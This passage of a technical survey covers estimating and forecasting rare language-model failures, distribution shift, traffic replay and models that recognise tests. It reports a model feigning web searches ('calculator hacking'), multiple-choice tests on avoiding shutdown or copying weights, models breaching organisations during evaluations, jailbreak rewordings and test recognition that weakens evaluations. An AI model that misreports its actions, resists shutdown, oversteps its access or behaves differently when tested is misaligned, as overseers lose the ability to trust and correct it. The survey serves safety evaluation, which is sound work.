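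| Coverage | Direct failure rate | Extrapolation (ALE) | Reweighting the same batch | Reweighting after a judged pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 12% | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 61% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 97% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 7.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

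Reweighting is the better method when coverage is nearly complete, but when coverage is low, its estimates can be wrong by a factor of about 75 and still look precise. For the target in the top row, the 95% interval around the same-batch estimate ran from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count.

Extrapolation held up better, but not always, and a hypothetical case with two forms of failure shows why. At the measurement point, form A has a rate of 10%, which falls by a factor of e² per unit of α. Form B has a rate of 0.1%, which falls by a factor of only e^0.5. Five units away, A's rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and B accounts for most of the true rate of 9 × 10⁻⁵. But nearly all the failures at the measurement point are of form A, so the slope reflects A, and the extrapolated estimate is about 18 times too low.

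In this case, the accuracy of reweighting 1,000 samples depends on how many form-B failures they happen to include. The expected number is one. If there are none, which happens 37% of the time, the estimate is also about 18 times too low. If there is one, the estimate is about right, and if there are three, it is nearly three times too high. The estimate of 11 in the table probably arose in much the same way, since Reichherzer and colleagues attribute such overestimates to a single heavily weighted failure.

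The other methods all have the same problem. Iterative Unalignment can concentrate on the outputs that its training signal favours, a random walk can miss an isolated group of answers, and Weighted Ensemble sampling may never draw the beginning of an unusual failure. The tester would need to know each method's coverage to decide which estimate to trust, but can learn it only through the direct counting that these methods are meant to avoid.

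### Choosing a method

For failures more common than about 10⁻⁴, naive sampling is usually the best choice. Showing with 95% confidence that one prompt's elicitation probability is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 answers, none of them a failure, and no access to the model's weights. Naive sampling also gives an upper bound with a stated δ. None of the six methods can do this at a useful level, because none can rule out an unseen form of failure. Steering is worth using at this level when a test covers many prompts, because using 10 to 20 times fewer samples then saves a large number in total.

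Below that, the choice depends mostly on what the tester has. A developer who has the versions from before and after safety training can use ALE if the training made the failure rarer. An outside evaluator who has the weights of only one version can't, and would need steering, a trained proposal or Weighted Ensemble sampling. A trained proposal suits a very rare failure with an obvious precondition, such as a particular command, that can be detected from the model's token probabilities. Weighted Ensemble sampling suits failures that build up gradually, and testers who expect to revise the definition of failure. Markov-chain sampling needs a score that rises steadily towards the failure, so it suits failures that are a matter of degree, such as toxic text, better than yes-or-no failures, such as an agent deleting a database.

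Someone who can only send prompts and read answers through a company's interface can't use any of these methods as tested. The methods also mostly can't be used on agents yet. The trained proposals were tested on outputs of up to 50 tokens, and the steered ones on single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. An agent may write thousands of tokens in one task, and over 2,000 tokens a ratio of 1.1 per token compounds to about 10⁸³. Angell and colleagues give formulas for extending their method to reasoning models and to conversations with a simulated user, but did not test them.

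A second method that can fail for a different reason is a useful check on any estimate. ALE produces an extrapolated and a reweighted estimate from the same batch, and a large gap between them is a warning that at least one is inaccurate. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because both start from the same failures. For a safety claim, it is prudent to report the larger estimate.

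The tester can also check any proposal whose token probabilities are available. They collect failing answers from elsewhere, such as user reports, a red team or an older model, and calculate the weight each would have had. This takes only one pass through each model per answer, however rare the answer is. If some of these weights are thousands of times larger than those in the sample, the proposal undersamples that kind of failure, and the estimate is probably too low.

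## Carrying an estimate to deployment scale

Fixed-prompt methods estimate how often a model fails on one prompt. A deployed model receives millions of different prompts, and the worst of them have probably never appeared in a test. Suppose a developer measures failure rates on 1,000 prompts, and the model fails 7% of the time on the worst one. To decide whether to release the model, the developer needs to know how often it fails on the worst prompt in 100,000, or in 100 million.

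Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a way to forecast this in February 2025. They measure how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows, then extend the trend to the number of prompts expected in deployment. They assume that test and deployment prompts are independent draws from the same D, so only the number of prompts changes between testing and deployment.

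### The forecast step by step

1. Draw m prompts from D and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), where ln is the natural logarithm.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. With m = 1,000, the highest marks the top 0.1% of prompts and the tenth marks the top 1%.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through these ten points by least squares. S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
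5. For a deployment of n prompts, set S = 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert back to a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The slope a is negative, so ψ rises by the same amount each time n grows tenfold. Any value of ψ converts back to a valid probability, whereas a line fitted to p itself would eventually pass 1.

Suppose the test gives ψ = −1.5 at the top 1% and ψ = −1.0 at the top 0.1%. The score then rises by 0.5 per factor of ten:

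| Share of prompts | ψ | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.5 | 0.011 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.0 | 0.066 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.5 | 0.19 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 0.37 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Forecast |

No prompt in this test fails as often as 7% of the time, but the worst of 100,000 prompts is expected to fail more than a third of the time. An ordinary test would probably have missed this risk, because if the tester had taken one answer from each of the ten worst prompts, there is a 77% chance that all ten would have been harmless.

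### Why a straight line

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws. Its central theorem is similar to the central limit theorem, but for maxima instead of averages. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet (for heavy tails) or Weibull (for quantities with a ceiling).

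For the Gumbel family, the probability that the maximum exceeds x is

1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ and β set its location and spread. When x is large, this is very nearly exp(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in x with slope −1/β. The scores of single prompts have the same kind of tail, so Jones and colleagues call their procedure the *Gumbel-tail method*.

The theorem doesn't determine which family applies to ψ. The argument for Gumbel is an analogy with training, which is a reason to try the line but doesn't prove that it holds. A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of the computation used to train it. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, like −ln p here, and picking the worst of n prompts is a crude form of optimisation, so −ln p for the worst prompt might also fall as a power of n.

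Membership of the Gumbel family isn't enough either, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. The normal distribution belongs to it, but the logarithm of its tail curves downwards. The next table draws a line through the top 1% and top 0.1% of four standard distributions and extends it to one in 100,000:

| Distribution of scores | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Line at 1 in 100,000 | True value |
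|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.6 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Normal | 2.33 | 3.09 | 4.62 | 4.26 |
| Pareto (heavy tail, exponent 2) | 10 | 32 | 75 | 316 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.017 | 0.99999 |

The line is exact for the exponential distribution, is somewhat too high for the normal, and gives an impossible value for the uniform, which has no values above 1. The heavy-tailed distribution is the dangerous case because the line gives less than a quarter of the true value.

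### Three kinds of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three quantities. The first is the *worst-query risk*, the largest elicitation probability among the n prompts. Its forecast is the p in step 6. This risk matters most when someone can repeat a prompt that works.

The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability p exceeds a threshold τ. To forecast it, the tester finds the point on the line where p equals τ and reads off the corresponding rarity. In the worked example, p reaches 0.5 at about one prompt in 540,000, so a deployment of 100,000 prompts has about a 17% chance of containing at least one prompt that fails more than half the time.

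The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The aggregate risk can be close to 1 even when no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 50,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the worst-query risk is 0.0001 and the behaviour frequency at any ordinary threshold is zero, but the aggregate risk is 0.993. In the worked example, the top 1% of 100,000 prompts each fail at least 1.1% of the time. Those 1,000 prompts alone should produce at least 11 failures on average, so at least one failure is practically certain.

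Aggregate risk depends on the average of p over D, and ordinary prompts may contribute more to that average than extreme ones. Jones and colleagues therefore simulate the deployment by drawing a random rank for each prompt. They use the measured probabilities for most ranks and the line only for the top 1/m.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Each prompt was meant to extract a particular fact, and the team removed any prompt that already contained the fact's keyword. Most of the tests measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence stating the fact, which saves compute because it takes a single pass through the model. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models they came from.

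The team forecast worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from tests of 100 to 1,000, and compared each forecast with the true maximum. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores (the *log-normal method*), so that ordinary prompts determine the forecast. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, where 1 means wrong by a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
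|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, fixed harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, fixed harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

Most of the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were useful, with 72% accurate to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

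The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Going from 100 to 1,000 test prompts cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68, but cut the log-normal method's by only 0.08.

The last two rows of the table come from multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere. The team varied the operator's instructions, generating about 100,000 of them, and p was the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the misaligned answer. The errors in worst-query risk are tiny, partly because of the size of the probabilities. If ψ is really 0 and the forecast is 0.2, the predicted p is 0.44 instead of 0.37. If ψ is really −3 and the forecast is −2.8, the predicted p is 7 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is 38 times too high. The same error in ψ therefore matters much more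 for one exact harmful sentence than for a likely answer. On questions where no instructions in the test had pushed p above 0.5, which are the ones that need a forecast, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. A model's choice between two options may also be a poor guide to what it would do in open-ended work.

The test closest to practical use counted how many sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku contained the keyword to estimate p, the probability that a prompt produces it. The team used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest p among up to 10,000 deployment prompts. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude (a factor of 1.5), compared with 0.47 (a factor of 3) when the highest p in the test was used as the forecast. When every test prompt had p below 0.5 but some deployment prompt exceeded it, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of cases.

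Sampling answers also adds error. Suppose all 1,000 test prompts have p = 0.01 and the tester samples 100 answers to each. By chance, the ten highest measured rates will be about 4% to 6%, and a line fitted to them will rise even though every prompt has the same true rate. Sampling new answers to those ten prompts would expose the error. The single-prompt estimators that need less compute could also reduce the noise.

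Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to plan red-teaming. With a fixed budget, a red team can generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Choices based on the forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Errors built into the line

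Schwarzer and Niekum worked out why the method tends to overestimate. Even when the tail is perfectly straight, a line fitted through ten random points forecasts too high on average, and the excess grows the further the line is extrapolated. One cause is that the method fits log rank as a function of score and then inverts the line. The resulting rise in score per factor of ten is always at least as large as the rise from fitting score as a function of log rank.

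For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the forecast of ψ exceeds the true value by an average of 1.53 times the rise in ψ per 2.7-fold increase in prompts. With the slope from the worked example, this excess is 0.33, so if the true ψ were 0, the forecast would typically be about 0.33. The corresponding forecast of p would be 0.49, compared with a true value of 0.37. This tendency to overestimate is consistent with the 34% rate of underestimates.

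The forecast isn't an upper bound, even if it errs on the cautious side. Step 5 finds the score that one prompt in n exceeds. The chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63%, so even a perfect forecast is more likely than not to be below the actual maximum. A developer who wants only a 5% chance that any prompt exceeds the forecast should read the line at about one prompt in 20n. For the worked example's 100,000 prompts, that is one in 2 million, where p is 0.59 instead of 0.37. This accounts for chance variation between deployments, but not for a badly fitted line.

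### When the test misses a kind of prompt

The line can also be far too low. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly contain several. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line through them can't account for the trick. Importance sampling has the same weakness when its proposal misses a form of failure.

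Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which was given a secret password and told never to reveal it. Most prompts were moderately good attempts to extract the password, and about 0.3% contained a suffix that a search algorithm had optimised to extract it. In one illustration with a simpler set of prompts, the line gave ψ = −0.04 (p = 0.35) for the worst deployment prompt, but the actual value was 2.6 (p = 0.93).

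As a proposed remedy, they fine-tuned the model to reduce the gap between the forecast and the actual worst scores, which straightens the tail. On its own, this training often made the model predictable by making it worse, so they blocked every update that would raise a prompt's risk. On passwords not seen in training, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst prompt's chance of extracting the password fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. In three runs on a model with 8 billion parameters, the forecast improved by a factor of only 1.4.

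The result is promising for known attacks. However, the training prompts included optimised suffixes for other passwords, so the developer already had examples of the rare trick. A developer who has never seen the trick can't train on it, and a straight tail on their other prompts is no evidence about prompts that use it.

Real traffic may not have straight tails. Schwarzer and Niekum scored ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection on properties such as reply length, toxicity and the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The tails varied greatly between scores, and several flattened towards a ceiling, which made the forecasts too high. None of these scores is the probability of a complete harmful answer, whose tail could have another shape.

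### Forecasts for unseen prompts

Angell and colleagues tested a forecast that needs no straight line. They had a language model, Grok-3, reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each and estimated the elicitation probability of all 7,725 versions. They then put a random 30% in a test set and treated the rest as the deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with p at or below τ, the chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds τ is

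1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 3 of 2,300 test prompts exceed τ, there is a 73% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will exceed it. Angell and colleagues report that such forecasts were reliable at different thresholds.

This is a fairly mild test because the deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the test set. With a random split, nearly every question also has versions in both sets, so the deployment prompts were new in wording but not in topic. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any n if no test prompt exceeds τ, which is the case the Gumbel-tail method is meant to handle. The two methods could be combined by replacing the fixed harmful sentence with the less compute-intensive estimates of p, but Angell and colleagues did not try this.

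A test has to sample different wordings of each question, because the probability of a harmful answer can vary greatly between them. For one wording of one question, Phi-4's estimated probability is 5 × 10⁻¹². For the most harmful of 25 rewordings, none designed as an attack, it is 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 300 million times higher. In a direct check on 100 questions, with 100 tries per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original questions and 61% of the worst rewordings. A benchmark with one wording per question therefore represents the tail poorly, even if the tester measures each prompt precisely.

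### How far to trust the extrapolation

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a slope fitted to ten points has a standard error of at least about a third of its value. In the worked example, that allows a rise of 0.33 to 0.67 per factor of ten, if the line still passes through the measured value at one in 1,000. The forecast of the worst p among 100,000 prompts then ranges from 0.25 to 0.49, which is tolerable, but the forecast share of prompts with p above 0.5 ranges from one in 13 million to one in 110,000. In the misuse tests, averaging the forecasts from many test sets halved the error in behaviour frequency, so much of that error came from random variation between test sets. Fitting more than ten points would also reduce the error, but would include less extreme prompts, where the tail is less likely to be straight.

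Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because generating true values for larger deployments would have taken too many resources. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 test prompts to ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day means fitting a line over one order of magnitude and extending it across more than six others. A bend in the tail or a rare prompting trick anywhere in that range would make the forecast wrong, and nobody could detect the problem from the ten points used to fit the line. A larger test is the best protection, since it shortens the extrapolation and is more likely to include the rare prompts.

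The forecasts also don't account for learning. In the misuse tests, the model that wrote the prompts got no feedback on which of them worked. Real attackers see which prompts work, and they repeat and share them. In the worked example, someone who finds the one prompt in 100,000 with p = 0.37 and tries it ten times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The forecast for independent draws gives the chance of finding that prompt by luck, but not how often people will use it afterwards.

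Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic after release. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability so far and estimate how many more queries the model can handle before the risk passes a limit. Recent traffic reflects what users have learned, and it soon provides far more than 1,000 prompts. The warning can still come too late if a new jailbreak spreads faster than the developer updates the forecast.

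## What a change in the inputs does to each guarantee

The forecasts in the previous section assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same D. In practice they differ because users learn which prompts work, operators add tools, and the news changes what people ask about. This *distribution shift* affects worst-case and distributional claims very differently.

### Worst-case claims and the edge of S

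The claim that no input in S fails doesn't depend on how often each input arrives. It would still hold if every user switched to the same topic, or if an attacker sent the strangest input in S a million times. The same is true of a bound p(x) ≤ ε that holds for every prompt in S.

The claim covers nothing outside S, and it is easy to leave S without noticing. A proof for prompts of up to 4,000 tokens does not cover a prompt of 4,001. A proof about one set of weights does not cover the model after fine-tuning, or after an engineer rounds the weights to make the model run faster. If a model can call a search tool, the search results are part of its input, so a new tool can bring in inputs outside S.

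Claims about agents usually also assume something about the environment, such as that a test machine has no connection to live systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Any claim that relied on those tests being isolated therefore made a false assumption.

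A proof still bounds the overall failure probability when a few inputs fall outside S. If at most one input in 10,000 does, that probability is at most 10⁻⁴, even if the model fails on all of those inputs. A developer can also use a program to reject inputs outside S before they reach the model. This works for conditions that a program can check, such as the length of a prompt, but not for assumptions about the rest of the world.

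### How far a shift can raise a distributional bound

Let D′ be the new distribution, and let p and p′ be the failure probabilities under D and D′. The model, its settings and C stay the same. If outputs are sampled, the random numbers can count as part of the input, as Hilton suggests. With no limit on the shift, p′ can be as high as 1, because D′ might consist entirely of failing inputs. Any guarantee therefore needs a limit on how far D′ is from D, and there are several ways to measure that distance.

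*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any set of inputs. The failing inputs are one such set, so

p′ ≤ p + TV.

If p = 10⁻⁶ and the total variation is 0.01, p′ can be about 0.01, which is 10,000 times the original bound.

The other measures use the *density ratio* w(x) = D′(x)/D(x), which is how many times more likely x has become. If w(x) is at most B for every input, no set of inputs becomes more than B times as likely, so

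p′ ≤ B × p.

With B = 1,000, the bound rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³.

Sometimes the ratio is very large for a few inputs and only its mean square over D, written M₂ here, is under control. The new failure probability p′ is the average over D of w(x) × C(M(x)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the mean squares, and the mean square of a yes/no quantity is just its probability. This gives

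p′ ≤ √(p × M₂).

With M₂ = 100, p′ can be √(10⁻⁶ × 100) = 0.01.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from new to old is the average of ln w(x) over inputs from D′, in units called nats. Sorting the inputs into just two groups, failing and not failing, can only reduce the divergence, so

p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL.

For p = 10⁻⁶ and a divergence of one nat, the largest p′ that satisfies this is 0.095. If the divergence were one nat from the old distribution to the new one instead, p′ could be as large as 0.63.

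The last column of the table gives the bound a developer would need before the shift to be sure of 10⁻⁶ after it:

| Size of the shift | Bound after the shift, from 10⁻⁶ | Bound needed before the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation 0.01 | about 0.01 | None is low enough |
| Density ratio at most 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Mean squared density ratio 100 | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| KL divergence of one nat | about 0.1 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁰⁰⁰ |

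These bounds allow for a shift that moves as much probability as possible onto failing inputs, but most shifts are milder. Suppose a product keeps 37% of its former traffic and drops the rest. Each remaining input becomes 2.7 times as likely, which is a divergence of one nat, but p′ is at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. The same divergence can therefore mean a failure rate of at most about three in a million or one as high as one in ten, depending on whether the shift favours failing inputs. We can't tell whether it does for failures that nobody has seen.

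A shift too small to notice can also push the failure probability far above a small ε. Suppose one message in 10,000 starts to contain a new jailbreak that always works. The total variation is only 10⁻⁴, but the failure probability rises to about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the claimed bound of 10⁻⁶. A developer who reads 1,000 recent messages will probably see no example. By the zero-failure rule, ruling out a new kind of message as rare as one in a million takes about 3 million messages, which the developer could instead use to certify the model again on the new traffic.

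### Reweighting an old test

If the tester knows how the distribution has changed, the old test results may still be usable. Suppose coding questions grow from 10% to 30% of traffic, and nothing changes within the coding questions or within the rest. The density ratio is 30/10 = 3 for coding questions and 70/90 ≈ 0.78 for the rest. Weighting the old results by these ratios, as in importance sampling, gives an estimate for the new traffic.

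If the old test had no failures, the weighted estimate is zero, and the tester needs a bound instead. The tester can get one by keeping each old run with probability w(x)/3 and discarding the others. On average a third of the runs remain, and they are a fair sample from the new distribution. A test with 3 million clean runs shrinks to about 1 million, and the 95% bound rises from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶. With a maximum ratio of 1,000 instead of 3, only about 3,000 runs would remain and the bound would be 10⁻³, as before.

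The ratios are hard to know. Topic shares are easy to measure, but calculating the ratios from them assumes that nothing changes within either group, and a new jailbreak hidden in coding questions would violate that assumption. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of input that never appeared in the old test.

### Certificates for every nearby distribution

Other methods don't need to know D′, only that it is close to D. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure closeness by the *Hellinger distance* ρ, where

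ρ² = ½ Σ (√D(x) − √D′(x))².

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The certificate treats the model as a black box, so it works for large networks. It has been applied to a full-sized image classifier and to the language model BERT.

For a yes/no failure, their theorem simplifies to

p′ ≤ (√(p(1 − s)) + √(s(1 − p)))², where s = ρ²(2 − ρ²).

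If a share s of the new traffic is of a kind that never occurred under D, and the rest is unchanged, the distance is exactly ρ.

If p = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.1, then s = 0.0199 and the bound on p′ is about 0.02. With ρ = 0.01, s is about 0.0002 and the bound is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 230 times p. Guaranteeing p′ ≤ 10⁻⁵ would require a distance ρ below about 0.0015, so only about five inputs in a million could be new.

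In the coding example, the certificate's bound is loose because it covers every shift of a given size. Moving from 10% to 30% coding questions is a shift of about 0.18 in Hellinger distance, for which the certificate only guarantees a failure probability of at most 6.6%. Reweighting gave 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the same change because it used the fact that only the topic shares had moved.

Showing that real traffic is within the distance is also a problem. Weber and colleagues note that a finite sample is at distance 1 from any continuous distribution. Similarly, two text logs that share no prompt are at distance 1 from each other, even if they come from the same users in the same week. The distance therefore means little without an assumed model of how the traffic changes.

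Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid the overlap problem by using the *Wasserstein distance*, roughly the average distance that inputs have to move to turn D into D′. This distance stays meaningful even when the two distributions have no inputs in common, where the total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. To get the guarantee, the developer has to deploy a model that adds random noise to every input, as in randomized smoothing. Unlike ordinary smoothing certificates, this guarantee limits only the average change, so individual inputs can change by more than the limit.

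If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the average move is r, the failure probability rises by at most erf(r/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.05, this bound is 8 percentage points. Limiting the rise to 10⁻⁶ would require an r of no more than about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The method is therefore not useful for rare catastrophic failures, but it is useful for ordinary accuracy when the colour or brightness of pictures changes, a case Kumar and colleagues tested.

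### Testing on a deliberately wide distribution

A tester can allow for a shift in advance by building a D that includes the range of inputs that might arrive, with many languages, attack styles, tool setups and conversation lengths. If one component has weight v in D and failure probability q, it contributes v × q to the total failure probability. When that total is at most ε, q is at most ε/v. For example, if the overall bound is 10⁻⁹, a component with weight 0.01 has a bound of 10⁻⁷.

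With 100 equally weighted components, the bound of 10⁻⁷ also holds for every mix of them, including traffic from a single component. This is the main benefit, because developers often know roughly what kinds of prompts will arrive but have little idea of their proportions.

Using a wide distribution does not reduce the number of samples needed. Certifying a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ over the whole distribution takes 3 billion clean runs, about 30 million from each component, the same number needed to certify 10⁻⁷ for one component directly.

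Some recent certificates use distributions of this kind. *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds for individual prompts, then samples prompts from a distribution meant to cover attacks, jailbreaks and the contexts in which someone might make a request. For each of five models, it finds with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test are risky. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a non-vacuous certificate for a collection of jailbreak attempts. The certified distribution may contain adversarial prompts and long conversations, but the certificate holds only if the generating model, the sampling settings, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the prompt distribution all stay the same.

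In the extreme case, D could be made uniform over all possible inputs, for example by adding more and more noise to the training data. Xu notes in a post for the Alignment Research Center that this distribution is certain to include any catastrophic input that exists, but that most of the inputs it includes are unrealistic. If there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings, each also has a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a bound on the overall failure probability would tell us nothing about a particular string unless it was below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A wide distribution therefore needs an estimator that can estimate very small probabilities.

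### How much rewording changes the failure rate

The bounds above show what a shift could do. Experiments on language models show what some shifts actually do, and rewording a question is among the simplest. One of the questions that Angell and colleagues reworded in 25 ways asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated these probabilities of a harmful answer:

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording | Increase |
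|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 200,000 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 2 million times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 2,000 times |

If 1% of the people who ask this question switched from the original wording to the worst one, Llama's failure probability on it would rise from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.0028. A topic filter would not detect the switch, because people would still be asking about the same thing.

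The exact increases are uncertain because the small probabilities come from importance sampling and may be too low. A typical rewording is also less harmful than the worst of 25. The high probabilities are more reliable because ordinary sampling gave similar estimates.

### Replaying real traffic

The most direct way to reduce the shift between test and deployment is to test on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. The share of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour is a forecast of its rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

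When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay did no better overall than guessing that every rate would stay the same, mainly because many rates hardly changed.

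The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error. They ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with its behaviour in deployment, which isolates differences between the simulated and real environments. They also compared its behaviour on older and newer conversations in the same simulated environment, which isolates the shift in inputs. The largest errors came mostly from the environment. Without them, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

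Forecasts based on older conversations were less accurate but still useful. Those from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent traffic. For failures of this kind, ordinary changes in what people ask seem to matter far less than the worst-case bounds would allow.

That is encouraging, but the evidence concerns failures common enough to count. The study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 3 in 100,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. They also warn that their results don't show robustness to a sudden change in a model's abilities, since old conversations may not require a new ability. The replay left out business accounts,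 the API and conversations with attached files, so its D was only part of OpenAI's traffic.

Agents are harder to replay because their inputs include the results of their own actions. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the tool results. At first, a model shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could use the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

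### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. In the same study, GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and classified at least 98.9% of those from every type of conventional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of production conversations. The total variation between the two distributions is at least the difference between these rates, so it is at least 0.93. A shift that large makes the total-variation bound useless. For replayed conversations, three measures of test recognition were all within a factor of 2.6 of their production values.

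Other measurements also show that recognition is common. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models classified 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three developers scored highest in its family. A score of 0.89 implies a total variation of at least 0.53.

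A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted or act on it. There is some evidence, though, that recognising tests affects testing in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between evaluation and deployment prompts in all six models it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model frequently said it was being tested, which made the results seem unreliable.

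Replay may not remove every clue that a transcript is being replayed. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real transcripts with new ones, and the identity of the model that wrote the original still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in the scores. A new model could notice that another model had written its earlier replies. Nobody has shown that models use this clue to recognise a replay, but a more capable model might pick it up.

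### A model that waits for deployment

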